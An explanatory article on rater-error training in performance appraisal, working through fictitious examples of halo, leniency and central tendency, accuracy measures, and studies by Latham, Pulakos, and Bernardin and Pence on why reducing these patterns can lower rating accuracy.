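# Why training raters to avoid halo and leniency can lower rating accuracy

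## Halo, leniency, and how the accuracy of a rating is measured

Rater-error training teaches people who score other people's work to avoid a few common scoring patterns, which the trainer calls errors. Employers give it to managers before performance appraisals, and psychologists have tried it on students in laboratory experiments. The usual targets are halo, where one person gets much the same score on every quality; leniency, where everyone gets high scores; and central tendency, where everyone's scores are near the middle of the scale. The training often weakens these patterns, but in 1980 the psychologists Bernardin and Pence reported that raters who had taken it were less accurate than raters with no training.

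Training can reduce halo and leniency and still lower accuracy because researchers calculate these errors and accuracy differently. They compute halo and leniency from a rater's scores alone. To compute accuracy, they compare those scores with the scores the work deserved, so somebody has to know the deserved scores.

In this literature, the ratee is the person or thing being scored. It is usually an employee or an actor playing one, but it could also be an essay or a computer program's answer to a question. A dimension is one of the separate qualities on the scoring form.

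### Three patterns in one set of scores

In a hypothetical example, raters score three written answers, A, B and C, on four dimensions from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4. The top rows of the table show the true scores, which are the reference scores the answers deserve. The other rows show the scores of three fictitious raters, each of whom shows only one of the patterns.

| Rater | Answer | Clarity | Correctness | Completeness | Tone |
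|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| | B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| | C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Halo | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leniency | A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| | B | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| | C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Central tendency | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| | B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| | C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The halo rater has formed one opinion of each answer and entered it four times. The row of 3s for Answer C hides that it is fairly complete but unclear and mostly wrong. In scores, halo means that one ratee's scores lie close together across dimensions, or that the dimensions rise and fall together from one ratee to the next. The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, and *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) lists his 1920 work among the first landmarks of the field. He described a tendency to think of a person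 as generally good or generally inferior, which would produce high correlations between supposedly different qualities. Rugg, who studied the US Army's personnel ratings shortly afterwards, likewise blamed the weakness of any single rater's judgment on "general attitudes toward our associates and subordinates".

The lenient rater has added a point to every score, which leaves the differences between the answers unchanged. Leniency in this sense means giving scores that are higher, on average, than the work deserves. Kingsbury had already distinguished high raters from low ones in 1922, but when Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, it described raters who "rate well above the midpoint of the scales used". Good work can deserve scores well above the midpoint, so a rater who is lenient by Kneeland's definition may not be scoring the work too high.

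Kingsbury's 1922 paper also described a fear of making distinctions, an early form of the idea now called central tendency. The third rater in the table shows this tendency, changing each 6 to a 5 and each 2 to a 3. Saal and colleagues recommend using "central tendency" only for scores that bunch around the midpoint, and "range restriction" for scores that bunch anywhere, including at the top.

These patterns soon became measures of rating quality. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, an early textbook, lists a wide spread of scores and the absence of halo among its criteria for comparing rating methods. The same passage cautions that the greater the spread, the greater the gross error of any single rating. Present-day advice uses the same terms but omits this caution. Dartmouth's *Common Rater Errors*, a guidance page for managers, lists halo, leniency and central tendency as errors of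 judgment and tells managers to ask themselves whether they are looking at each of an employee's competencies separately.

### How researchers compute the error measures

For halo, one common method takes a single ratee and computes the standard deviation of that ratee's scores across the dimensions:

SD = √( sum of (score − ratee's mean score)² ÷ number of dimensions )

Answer C's true scores are 2, 2, 5 and 3. Their mean is 3 and the squared differences from it add up to 6, so the standard deviation is √(6 ÷ 4), or 1.22. The halo rater's scores are all 3s, so their standard deviation is 0. A small standard deviation means strong halo.

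The other common method correlates two dimensions across ratees. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the ratees who score well on one dimension also score well on the other. The true clarity scores (6, 4, 2) differ from their mean by 2, 0 and −2, and the true correctness scores (5, 5, 2) differ from theirs by 1, 1 and −2. The products of these differences add up to 6, and their squares add up to 8 for clarity and 6 for correctness, so the correlation is 6/√(8 × 6) = .87. The halo rater gives the three ratees 5, 4 and 3 on every dimension, so every correlation is 1.00. Researchers average the correlations over all pairs of dimensions and treat a high average as halo.

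The most popular measure of leniency is the rater's mean score minus the midpoint of the scale. Researchers usually measure bunching by the standard deviation of the scores a rater gives all the ratees on one dimension. The standard deviation is 1.63 for the true clarity scores and 0.82 for the central-tendency rater's scores of 5, 4 and 3.

Different measures with the same name can disagree. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than twenty articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of computing halo and three of computing leniency. In their own study, police sergeants scored their subordinates on two kinds of rating form. One form produced less halo as measured by the correlations between dimensions, but the other produced less as measured by the standard deviation within each ratee. This can happen when a rater squeezes scores towards the middle of the scale, which also pulls each ratee's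 scores together. The fictitious central-tendency rater has an average standard deviation within ratees of 0.71, against 1.05 for the true scores, and so appears to show some halo, even though the correlations between that rater's dimensions are exactly those of the true scores.

We can compute these figures without knowing the true scores, which makes them convenient but also means that accurate ratings can score badly on them. If answer A had deserved a 5 on everything, B a 4 and C a 3, the halo rater would have made no mistakes, but the halo measures would still be at their worst possible values. Similarly, the leniency measure would still be +1.00 if each answer's true scores had been one point higher, even though the lenient rater would then have been exactly right.

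The assumption behind the midpoint, that the average employee performs at the middle of the scale, is usually false at work. Saal and colleagues point out that employers use selection and training precisely so that employees perform better than that. The problem is worse when many raters score a single ratee, as when students evaluate one teacher. A high average may then mean lenient raters or an exceptional teacher, and the data cannot distinguish the two. A small spread across dimensions is also ambiguous, since some people are consistently good or consistently bad.

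### Where true scores come from

No instrument measures something like "motivating a subordinate", so a true score for it is hard to get. The psychologist Walter Borman dealt with this problem by creating the performances to be rated. His *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979) described the method for two jobs: a recruiter interviewing a candidate, rated on six dimensions, and a manager talking with a problem subordinate, rated on seven.

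Borman first had five experts estimate how strongly each pair of dimensions is correlated when people actually do the job. Their estimates agreed well, with intraclass correlations of .82 and .81, where 1 is complete agreement. He then set the mean of every dimension at 4.0 on a 7-point scale and the standard deviation at 1.5, and generated score profiles for eight recruiters and eight managers that reproduced the experts' correlations. Each of the 16 profiles had its own script, which actors performed on videotape in a scene of five to nine minutes. One actor played the same difficult subordinate opposite all eight managers.

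Borman used the average ratings of fourteen experts as the true scores, rather than the intended profiles, because a script may miss its target and an actor may overdo a part. Seven of the experts were graduate students in psychology and seven were practising industrial psychologists. They studied the scripts and the scales beforehand, then scored the tapes with time to review their notes. Some had written scripts or acted, but none knew the intended scores or rated their own performance. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, reported a median intraclass correlation of .97 among the fourteen. For a typical dimension, their average ratings correlated .91 with the intended scores, though on one dimension the correlation was only .42.

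The results look like real people's uneven records. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983), a master's thesis that used the manager tapes, lists the true scores. One manager has a 6.92 for structuring and controlling the interview and a 3.26 for establishing rapport. Another has nearly the reverse, 2.77 and 5.93. A rater who gave either manager the same score on both dimensions would be badly wrong on at least one.

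Borman (1978), in *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings*, studied very knowledgeable raters with ample opportunity to observe, and still found their agreement "far from perfect". This is consistent with the .97 if that figure describes the average of fourteen experts, because an average is much more reliable than any one expert's rating. On that reading, the standard conversion formula puts the agreement between two individual experts at about .70. The average is then a reliable measure of how experts see these tapes, but it could still reflect a belief that all the experts share. The correlations that Borman built into the scripts themselves came from five experts' beliefs about how the dimensions go together.

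### Distance, correlation and Cronbach's components

With true scores in hand, a researcher can grade the raters. Distance accuracy is the average gap between a rating and its true score, ignoring the sign:

distance = sum of |rating − true score| ÷ number of ratings

Smaller values of this measure are better, and Pulakos computed it for each dimension separately, across the ratees. Correlational accuracy is the correlation, across ratees, between a rater's scores and the true scores on a dimension. Its maximum is 1, and higher values are better. The fictitious halo rater's scores of 5, 4 and 3 correlate 1.00 with the true scores on clarity, .87 on correctness, .50 on tone and 0 on completeness, for an average of .59.

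The next table sets these results beside the error measures, with plain averages over ratees or dimensions where there are several figures.

| Rater | SD within a ratee | Correlation between dimensions | Mean minus midpoint | SD across ratees | Distance accuracy | Correlational accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1.05 | .14 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Halo | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.83 | .59 |
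| Leniency | 1.05 | .14 | +1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Central tendency | 0.71 | .14 | +0.17 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The lenient rater is the worst of the three by distance but has a perfect correlation. Which measure matters depends on what the scores are for. The lenient rater's scores correctly identify the best of the three answers, but anyone who uses them to fail every answer below 4 will pass work that should fail. In practice, raters who do well by one measure usually do well by the other. Among the 108 students in Pulakos's experiment, the two measures correlated at −.79, which is negative because a smaller distance means greater accuracy.

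The central-tendency rater comes closest to the true scores by distance. This result is partly specific to the example, in which the rater ranked the answers correctly on every dimension and only understated the gaps between them. A rater who gave 4 to everything would have a distance of 1.17, worse than anyone in the table, and no correlation with the true scores, because the ratings would not vary. But in general, raters who cannot reliably tell people apart make smaller errors if they keep their scores close together. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist at the University of Illinois, derived this algebraically in the 1950s, contradicting the older belief that bunching scores only makes them less accurate.

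The same algebra gave the field its anatomy of accuracy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, was writing about people who predict how someone else will fill in a questionnaire, but the analysis carries over to ratings if questionnaire items become dimensions. He added up the squared differences between predictions and actual answers and showed that the total splits into four parts. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, a paper for the US Air Force, attached most of them to a practical use:

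- Elevation is the gap between the rater's overall mean and the true overall mean, and it shows whether the rater judges the group as a whole too high or too low.
- Differential elevation concerns each ratee's average over all dimensions, which is what a supervisor needs to get right when choosing whom to promote.
- Stereotype accuracy concerns the group's average on each dimension, which matters for deciding what training the whole group should have.
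- Differential accuracy concerns what remains, namely which ratee is strong on which dimension, and an employee needs this from a rater in order to know what to improve.

In the table, the lenient rater's error is all in elevation, while the halo rater's is all in differential accuracy. The halo rater gets the overall mean, the average for each of the three answers and the average for each of the four dimensions exactly right, so no other component contributes to that rater's error.

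Borman argued that differential accuracy is usually the only component worth measuring, since the aim is normally to put people in the right order on some dimension. His index, which other researchers adopted, is the plain correlation described above. It differs from Cronbach's component, which removes each ratee's overall level before comparing. Borman's correlation leaves that level in, so a rater can get a respectable figure just by knowing who is better in general. The halo rater does this, scoring .59 with no knowledge of anyone's strengths and weaknesses. An experiment that reports only correlational accuracy may therefore penalize halo lightly, and one that reports only distance may penalize leniency heavily.

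### True halo and illusory halo

In the true scores, clarity and correctness correlate at .87 because the clear answers in this small set also tended to be the correct ones. This kind of correlation, which exists in the ratees themselves, is true halo. Illusory halo is the correlation that a rater adds to it. The dimensions correlate at an average of 1.00 in the halo rater's scores and .14 in the true scores, so this rater's illusory halo is .86.

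Borman's tapes also contain true halo. One manager does badly at everything, with true scores between 1.50 and 3.57 on all seven dimensions. A rater who gave that manager a 2 or a 3 on every dimension would show strong halo by the standard deviation measure but would be nearly right.

Separating true halo from illusory halo requires true scores. Pulakos compared the correlations among each student's ratings with the correlations among the true scores. She also measured leniency against true scores, as the distance of a student's mean rating from the true mean rather than from the midpoint of the scale. These comparisons are seldom possible outside the laboratory. The later review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* treats the question of how to separate true from illusory halo as unresolved, and as one reason to doubt the idea of halo as a rater error.

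Illusory halo does reduce accuracy. Cronbach describes a judge who predicts one trait perfectly and believes that a second trait always goes with it. If the two are unrelated, the judge will make errors on the second. Cronbach also cites similar clinical data from Crow, who had judges predict the first word a patient would miss on a vocabulary test and the highest level the patient would reach. The judges tended to expect the two results to go together. They did well when this was true, but they could not be accurate on both when the relation was reversed.

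But a rater who believes two qualities are unrelated, when in fact they rise and fall together, will also misjudge the second one, and that rater's scores will show low halo. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a rater has assumed too weak a link or too strong a one, and rater-error training pushes both kinds of rater toward lower halo. So before we can say whether such training helps, we need to know whether a pattern that looks like error makes ratings less accurate.

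## The view that halo and leniency are errors to be trained away

Until about 1980, most researchers who trained raters assumed that halo and leniency make ratings less accurate. In their view, a rater who forms one general opinion of an employee and bases every rating on it has not judged the separate qualities. They thought this happened often and did practical harm, but that training could correct it.

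The harm comes from the decisions that depend on ratings. Pulakos notes that ratings are often the only evidence an employer has when choosing whom to promote or train, or when checking whether its hiring tests pick good workers. If a supervisor gives every subordinate a 6, the ratings cannot help anyone choose between them, and an employee with a 5 on every dimension learns nothing about what to improve. The Hamburg Open Online University adds, in *Goals of Rater Error Training (RET)*, that employees lose trust in ratings that do not reflect their performance, and that employers find decisions based on such ratings hard to defend in court. *Keeping Your Data Clean*, a 1989 ATD article for corporate trainers, argues that managers cannot control an employee's troubles at home or the state of the economy, but can learn to observe, document and evaluate better, which will improve their decisions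 about people.

Psychologists also had a scientific reason. To find out whether a hiring test works, they need a good measure of how well people later do the job. The lack of one is called the criterion problem. In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975) blamed much of this problem on rating errors. They cited a 1953 study by Lifson in which differences between raters accounted for up to a third of the variance in judgments of how fast people worked.

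Earlier researchers had mostly tried to reduce rating errors by redesigning the rating form, but managers kept making them. In 1952, Levine and Butler tried training supervisors who were overrating employees in the higher job grades and underrating those in the lower ones. They randomly assigned the supervisors to a lecture, a group discussion or no training. The lecturer explained the theory of rating, what was wrong with the earlier ratings and what each supervisor needed to do about it. In the discussion group, the leader only moderated while the supervisors discussed the problem and agreed on a solution. Only the discussion group changed its ratings.

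Latham and colleagues concluded that knowing about an error does not stop people from committing it. Wexley, Sanders and Yukl found similar evidence in a 1973 experiment with students on the contrast effect, the tendency to judge a person by comparison with whoever came just before. The students still showed this effect after a warning, and even after being given a fixed standard to compare applicants with. Only a workshop with practice and immediate feedback changed their ratings.

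### The 1975 workshop experiment

Latham and colleagues tested whether a workshop could remove several errors at once in experienced managers, and whether the effect would last. They recruited sixty managers from a large corporation, all of whom often appraised subordinates or selected new employees, and randomly assigned twenty each to a workshop, a group discussion and an untrained control group. The training covered halo, contrast effects, first impressions and similarity, which is the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself, but not leniency or central tendency.

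The workshop lasted nine hours. The trainees watched videotapes of a manager assessing job candidates and rated, from 1 to 9, how they thought the manager would score each candidate and how they would score the candidate themselves. In the halo exercise, the manager was so impressed by a candidate's background outside work that he also admired the candidate's highly dubious qualifications for the job. The trainees then compared and discussed their scores, which showed them how prone they were to the same mistake.

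The group discussion lasted six hours and used no tapes. The trainer defined each error and gave examples, and the managers supplied more from job interviews, appraisals and life outside work. They arrived at the same solutions as the workshop trainees but got no feedback on their own ratings.

Six months later, all sixty managers took the same tests. Each test had two versions, Form A and Form B, which differed only in something that should not have affected the score. Half of each group saw each version. In the halo test, the managers first read a folder about a candidate's work experience and references, which was very unfavourable in Form A and very favourable in Form B. Neither folder mentioned education. The managers then watched the candidate answer questions about education, and rated education along with other job-related factors. The education rating was the test for halo. The table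 gives the average scores, with Form A first in each pair.

| Error tested | Form A | Form B | Workshop | Discussion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Disadvantaged background | Middle-class background | 3.7, 4.7 | 4.8, 4.4 | 3.4, 5.9 |
| First impressions | Poor answers first | Good answers first | 7.5, 7.0 | 7.0, 4.7 | 5.8, 5.6 |
| Contrast | Average applicant after a strong one | Same applicant after a weak one | 5.8, 5.9 | 3.9, 4.6 | 3.0, 6.5 |
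| Halo | Unfavourable folder | Favourable folder | 8.1, 8.5 | 8.2, 8.4 | 6.8, 8.4 |

The untrained managers committed three of the four errors. They rated the same account of the candidate's education 8.4 after a favourable folder and 6.8 after an unfavourable one, and the folder explained 27 percent of the variance in their scores. The contrast effect was stronger, explaining 44 percent of the variance. The workshop managers showed no statistically significant gap on any test, and the discussion managers showed one only on the test of first impressions.

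The control group's scores are good evidence that general impressions influence ratings. The researchers chose what each manager read, so true halo cannot explain the gap between the two forms.

The evidence that training makes ratings better is weaker, because a group can pass these tests without rating accurately. In the contrast test, the workshop managers gave the average applicant about 5.9 on both forms together, and the discussion managers gave the same applicant about 4.3. Neither group showed a significant contrast effect, but their ratings differed by more than a point and a half, so they could not both have been accurate. Latham and colleagues did not compare the ratings with true scores.

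The groups were also small, with only ten managers for each form. In the similarity test, the workshop managers' scores differed by 1.0 between the two forms, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.2 to 3.2. That interval includes the untrained managers' difference of 2.5. The workshop may have removed the similarity error, but a test this small could easily have missed any that remained.

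The discussion group made only one error, and a warning against the opposite error seems to have caused it. The untrained managers gave nearly the same score whether the candidate's good answers came first or last, so they had no first-impression error to correct. The discussion managers gave 7.0 when the good answers came last and only 4.7 when the bad ones did, which means they gave too much weight to the later answers. Their trainers reported that the managers had thought first impressions too obvious a mistake to be worth discussing. Latham and colleagues suspected that, in proving the point, these managers "leaned over backwards".

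Latham and colleagues raised other doubts themselves. They had tested the managers on simulated cases, not real appraisals. The workshop was longer than the discussion and resembled the test, though interviews afterwards suggested that the managers had not known which error each tape was about. The trainees rated the workshop's usefulness in their jobs at 8.08 out of 9, against 6.25 for the discussion. Latham and colleagues thought the workshop slightly more effective, but recommended the discussion to organizations without the time and equipment for the workshop.

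### From fewer errors to greater accuracy

Many later trainers again judged success by the spread of the scores. Pulakos writes that in these programmes the trainer typically showed a distribution of ratings as an example of halo or leniency and told trainees to avoid it. Borman took this approach in 1975, when he gave ninety managers a lecture of a few minutes advising them not to cluster their scores across dimensions, and halo fell. Ivancevich's 1979 study, *Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Rater Training on Psychometric Error in Ratings*, also used rating distributions, and Pulakos lists it among the studies that succeeded in reducing such errors.

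Other attempts to train away these errors failed. Vance, Kuhnert and Farr lectured student raters, but this did not reduce halo, and Warmke and Billings found that two-hour discussions did not reduce it either. Pulakos found that only the workshop method of Latham and colleagues had reduced errors consistently.

In *Training Programs for Observers of Behavior* (1978), Spool reviewed this kind of research and concluded, in a passage Pulakos quotes, that "accuracy in observation can be improved by training raters to minimize rating errors". This was an inference, because few of the experiments had measured accuracy. The researchers had shown that training could reduce halo or leniency, and they assumed that reducing an error must make ratings more accurate. That follows only if the uniform scores were wrong to begin with and the raters changed them in the right direction.

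Both checks require true scores. In her 1983 review of the field, Pulakos discussed only four studies that had used even approximate true scores, and two of these appeared after Spool's review. Edmonds, in *The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation*, likewise found that most studies of rater training had measured errors rather than accuracy.

### Inside a training session

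Pulakos wrote out a complete session for her own experiment, in which error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. She followed the workshop method, with twelve to fifteen students in each session and about an hour and a half of training. The students rated managers in two of Borman's tapes on five dimensions, each from 1 to 7.

The trainer first defines a rating error as any systematic fault in judgment when appraising someone's performance. The trainer then hands out the rating scales, asks the students not to take notes during the tape, and introduces the first manager as "an example of a very good interviewer". The students watch the tape and have about five minutes to score the manager. Meanwhile, the trainer writes their names on a flipchart, then enters each student's scores beside the name for everyone to see.

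Next, the trainer asks students who gave high scores on every dimension to explain why. Pulakos expected them either to mention one or two things the manager did well or to point out that the trainer had called the manager effective. The trainer then asks students with more varied scores to explain theirs, expecting them to mention both strengths and weaknesses. After this, the trainer explains halo and tells students who gave either of the first two answers that they committed it.

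The trainer adds that people are not typically all good or all bad, and asks the group how to avoid halo. The trainer tries to draw out two answers, which are to ignore what others have said about the person and to look deliberately for both positives and negatives. Students whose scores are all between 3 and 5 then also have to explain themselves, and the trainer describes central tendency as a fear of using the ends of the scale.

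The students then watch and score a second manager. The trainer asks whether anyone compared the two managers, calls this a contrast error, and advises the students to decide what each level of performance looks like before they start rating. The last error is leniency. The trainer tells students who scored both managers high that they may be too lenient in general, and those who scored both low that they may be too strict. The trainer then asks everyone to keep these errors in mind while rating six more tapes.

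Pulakos gave the trainer the first manager's true scores to help direct the discussion, and told the trainer not to reveal them. She listed the second manager's true scores only in her script for accuracy training, a different programme that she tested in the same experiment.

| Dimension | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring and controlling the interview | 3.31 | 2.79 |
| Establishing and maintaining rapport | 3.69 | 1.50 |
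| Resolving conflict | 5.69 | 2.07 |
| Developing the subordinate | 6.08 | 2.71 |
| Motivating the subordinate | 5.77 | 2.29 |

Some correction was deserved in the first manager's case. A student who gave him a 6 on everything was within about a third of a point on the last three dimensions, but 2.69 too high on structure and 2.31 too high on rapport. The trainer's introduction had encouraged this mistake, so the exercise worked somewhat like the doctored folder in the 1975 test. Students who repeated the trainer's opinion had based their scores on hearsay and could learn from finding this out.

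But the students could not learn from the true scores which of their 6s were wrong. A student with five 6s on the flipchart heard that this pattern was an error, and only the group's discussion could suggest which scores to lower. Pulakos also made no allowance for a student who could support each high score with separate evidence. Uniform scores drew the trainer's attention to a student, and both expected explanations led to the same verdict.

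The second manager was the one on Borman's tapes who did badly at everything, so uniformly low scores were nearly accurate. A student who gave him a 2 on all five dimensions would have been off by an average of 0.47, compared with 1.12 for the student who gave the first manager all 6s. The students saw this manager soon after hearing that people are seldom all bad and that raters should look for positives. The error-training script does not include his true scores, so the trainer had no figures to show that uniform scores were nearly right for him.

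### Error training today

The Hamburg course is one of several that still offer this kind of training, and its goals include both avoiding rater errors and increasing accuracy. HOOU advises raters to judge on evidence only, to separate observation from judgment, and to take a test for unconscious biases. Unlike Pulakos's script, it also warns that lenient or bunched ratings may reflect the true spread of performance, for example in an elite department that hires only the best people, and that requiring a bell curve will not correct them. Graduate School USA's *Improving Audit Staff Evaluations Through Awareness of Rating Biases*, a lesson from an American training provider, defines leniency as "overusing the high end of the rating scale", without reference to how well the staff performed.

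The US government is now combining training with rules about how ratings are distributed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, argues in *Not Managing Performance* that inflated ratings are so entrenched that regulations will probably have to "force more normalized distributions". For senior executives, it has limited ratings above the middle level to 30 percent from fiscal year 2026. Federal agencies must adopt wider changes by January 2027, and supervisors will have to complete additional training, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*.

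Some of that training will be calibration exercises, in which supervisors review sample employees' files and preliminary ratings and practise defending difficult distinctions. OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) says the purpose is to teach supervisors to distinguish levels of performance, not to lower ratings. But it also lists reducing unintended rating inflation as a reason for calibration, and its sample plan has agencies refer the matter to a higher level when they cannot meet their distribution targets.

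Medical schools train the examiners who score students' performance with real or simulated patients. In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) name rater-error training as one of four main approaches, though only two of the twenty studies they reviewed included it. In one, 165 examiners took a course that covered biases, discussed videos, and reported how much they felt they had learned. In the other, from 2012, examiners discussed rater errors and practised scoring in a three-hour workshop. They later gave more varied scores than untrained examiners and failed more students. Thampy and colleagues report no comparison with reference scores for either study, so the 2012 examiners may have become better at recognizing weak students, or may only have learned to use more of the scale.

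## The view that error training teaches a new way of using the scale

Around 1980, several psychologists suggested that error training teaches raters little more than to use more of the scale. Such a habit of scoring in a certain way, whatever is being rated, is called a response set. A trainee about to give an employee 6s on five dimensions can avoid a halo error by changing two of them to 4s, without knowing whether the employee was weaker on those two.

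### Where the idea came from

Pulakos credits the idea to the psychologist Robert Wherry and to Landy and Farr, who reviewed the research on performance rating in 1980. They suggested that training concerned only with the distribution of scores would lower raters' average scores and the correlations between the dimensions they rate. This would look like less leniency and halo, but accuracy might also fall, because high averages and correlations may accurately describe the ratees. Schwab and two colleagues had raised that possibility in 1975.

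Wherry's own theory of rating helps to explain how this could happen. He developed it in 1952, and Bartlett edited it for republication thirty years later. Heneman (1984), in *The Effects of Rating Format and Rater Training on Performance Rating Accuracy*, summarizes it as an equation in which a rating is the weighted sum of four things:

rating = (a × ratee's true ability) + (b × rater's bias) + (c × influence of the environment) + (d × random error)

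Ratings are accurate when *a* is large and the other weights are small. Wherry's theory includes 17 theorems and 23 corollaries about what changes the weights. Heneman's list of the main factors includes keeping a diary of important incidents, the delay between seeing the work and rating it, knowing that one will have to justify the rating, and training in which activities to rate. It does not include how widely the finished scores should spread. A rule about spread gives the rater no more information about true ability. It may reduce a bias in the opposite direction, but it may also introduce a new one.

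According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), Landy and Farr argued that the search for rating error had reached the point of diminishing returns and that researchers should study what the rater brings to the task. Earlier work on rating scales had tended to treat all variation from raters as error.

Borman warned in 1975 that raters who avoid giving similar scores across dimensions may hide strengths or weaknesses that a person really has in several areas, according to Hartog's *A Systematic Evaluation of the Components of Frame-of-Reference Training* (1991).

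Pulakos added a second explanation. She argued that error training, especially when the trainer draws distributions on a flipchart, turns raters' attention away from what the ratee does and towards their own scores. As support, she cited laboratory experiments by Treisman and her colleagues in which people heard a different list of digits in each ear, knowing they would have to repeat only one list. They also had to tap the desk whenever they heard a letter in either ear. They caught about 80 percent of the letters in the ear they were attending to and about 23 percent in the other. Pulakos acknowledged that such tasks are much simpler than judging someone's work.

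If error training mainly distracts raters, it should do little harm to the accuracy of those who take it after watching the ratee, but if it teaches a habit of scoring, it should lower their accuracy too. Bernardin and Walter's 1977 study came close to testing this, because some of its 156 students had error training before a term of observing their instructors and others had it just before rating them. But the students were rating their real instructors, for whom nobody had true scores, and those who trained early also kept diaries, which might themselves have changed the ratings.

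### Bernardin and Pence's experiment

In 1978, Bernardin tested how well 80 students could identify rating errors and had them rate their instructors. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that the students who knew the errors best also made the fewest, by the usual measures. Bernardin concluded that people who can recognize an error take more care to avoid it. But the same result would appear if the students had simply learned which patterns to produce. Bernardin wrote that "we can only assume" that ratings with less measured error are more valid.

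He and Pence then tested that assumption. They predicted that error training would teach a response set, with lower average ratings, lower correlations between dimensions and possibly lower accuracy. They divided their raters, 72 undergraduate psychology students, into groups that received error training, accuracy training or no training.

The trainer in the error group defined the rating errors and illustrated them with score distributions. The students then discussed which distributions were desirable. Hartog traces this programme to Bernardin's 1978 training and to Borman's short lecture on halo.

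Accuracy training took 45 minutes and did not cover rating distributions. The students heard a lecture on the many sides of a job and why ratings should be fair and accurate. They then worked out for themselves the dimensions of a classroom instructor's job, defined them, and thought of examples of good, average and poor behaviour on each. They did not practise rating or receive feedback, and Hartog notes that they never saw the scale they would later use.

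All three groups then rated classroom instructors, using the same kind of material, which described or showed the instructors. The rating form used examples of behaviour to mark the levels of performance. The students made no ratings before the training, so the experiment could compare the groups but not show whether any one student rated better or worse after it.

Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy as the average gap between a student's ratings and a set of target scores, which came from a separate sample of students.

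The error-trained students showed the least halo and leniency of the three groups, as intended, but they were also significantly less accurate than the other two groups. Bernardin and Pence found no significant difference in accuracy between the accuracy-trained and untrained students.

Heneman, Hartog and Stamoulis agree on these results, but none gives the groups' average scores, so their accounts do not show how much accuracy the error-trained students lost. Heneman and Hartog disagree about some of the procedure. Heneman describes the material as videotapes of an instructor, while Hartog lists it as written vignettes. Heneman criticizes the error training as a lecture without practice or feedback, but Hartog includes it among the programmes that had both.

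The accuracy group's result is easier to explain. The students drew up their own dimensions, which may not have matched those on the form, and nobody told them what score a given behaviour should earn. With about 24 students per group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

### What a good set of scores is supposed to look like

Bernardin and Pence also challenged the reasons for calling these patterns errors. The usual measures rest on two assumptions. One is that the dimensions of a job are unrelated, so a rater who gives them similar scores must be mistaken. The other is that performance follows a normal distribution, with most people in the middle and equal numbers above and below, so a rater who gives many high scores must be too generous.

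They thought both assumptions might be false. Most jobs combine related tasks and skills, and Hartog gives the example of an experienced employee, who should receive high scores on most dimensions. A trainer who teaches that people are rarely good at everything is making a claim that perhaps nobody has checked for the people the trainees will rate.

Like Saal and colleagues' case against the midpoint, the case against a normal distribution starts from hiring, but it adds that many people who do a job badly leave or lose it. Suppose the performance of a firm's recruits is normally distributed around the midpoint of a 7-point scale, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the weakest quarter leave. Those who stay then average about 4.6. A supervisor who rated every one of them correctly would appear lenient by 0.6 of a point, and could remove this apparent leniency only by rating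 some people lower than they deserve.

This argument weakens the link between fewer measured errors and better ratings, but raters at work may still show leniency or illusory halo. A firm's employees may be better than average while its supervisors still overrate them. Stamoulis thought that most raters start out too lenient, and he predicted that a response set that lowers their scores should bring their overall average closer to the truth, improving the part of accuracy Cronbach called elevation. The training would correct the average without teaching raters anything about who is good at what. On this reasoning, whether error training helps or hurts depends on where the raters began and which part of accuracy the researcher measures.

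### Objections to the experiment

Heneman's most serious objection is that the target scores came from 27 undergraduates with no training as raters, and he calls the results "highly suspect" for this reason. The untrained group were also undergraduates, so the target showed how people like them tended to rate. If an instructor deserved a 4 and students typically gave a 5, the target would be 5. An untrained student who gave a 5 would then count as perfectly accurate, and an error-trained student who gave the deserved 4 would count as a point off.

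Averaging 27 people's ratings removes much of the carelessness of any one of them, and undergraduates have seen a lot of classroom teaching. But an average keeps any bias that the students share. The experiment therefore supports the response-set view's claim that error training changes how people score better than its claim that the training lowers accuracy. Error training moved the students' scores in the direction their trainer recommended. It also moved them away from the scores of ordinary students, but that is a loss of accuracy only if ordinary students were right. The same weakness may have hidden a benefit of accuracy training, since students who had learned to judge better than their classmates would not have come closer to the target.

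Experiments with expert true scores, such as Pulakos's, avoid this problem, and they vary in whether they show a loss or merely no gain.

Heneman also objected that Bernardin and Pence had used a poor method of error training, since lectures had previously done little to improve accuracy. If Hartog is right that the trainees practised and received feedback, this objection is much weaker. Better teaching might also lower accuracy further, because if raters are taught that certain distributions are good, a more effective workshop will produce more raters who aim for them.

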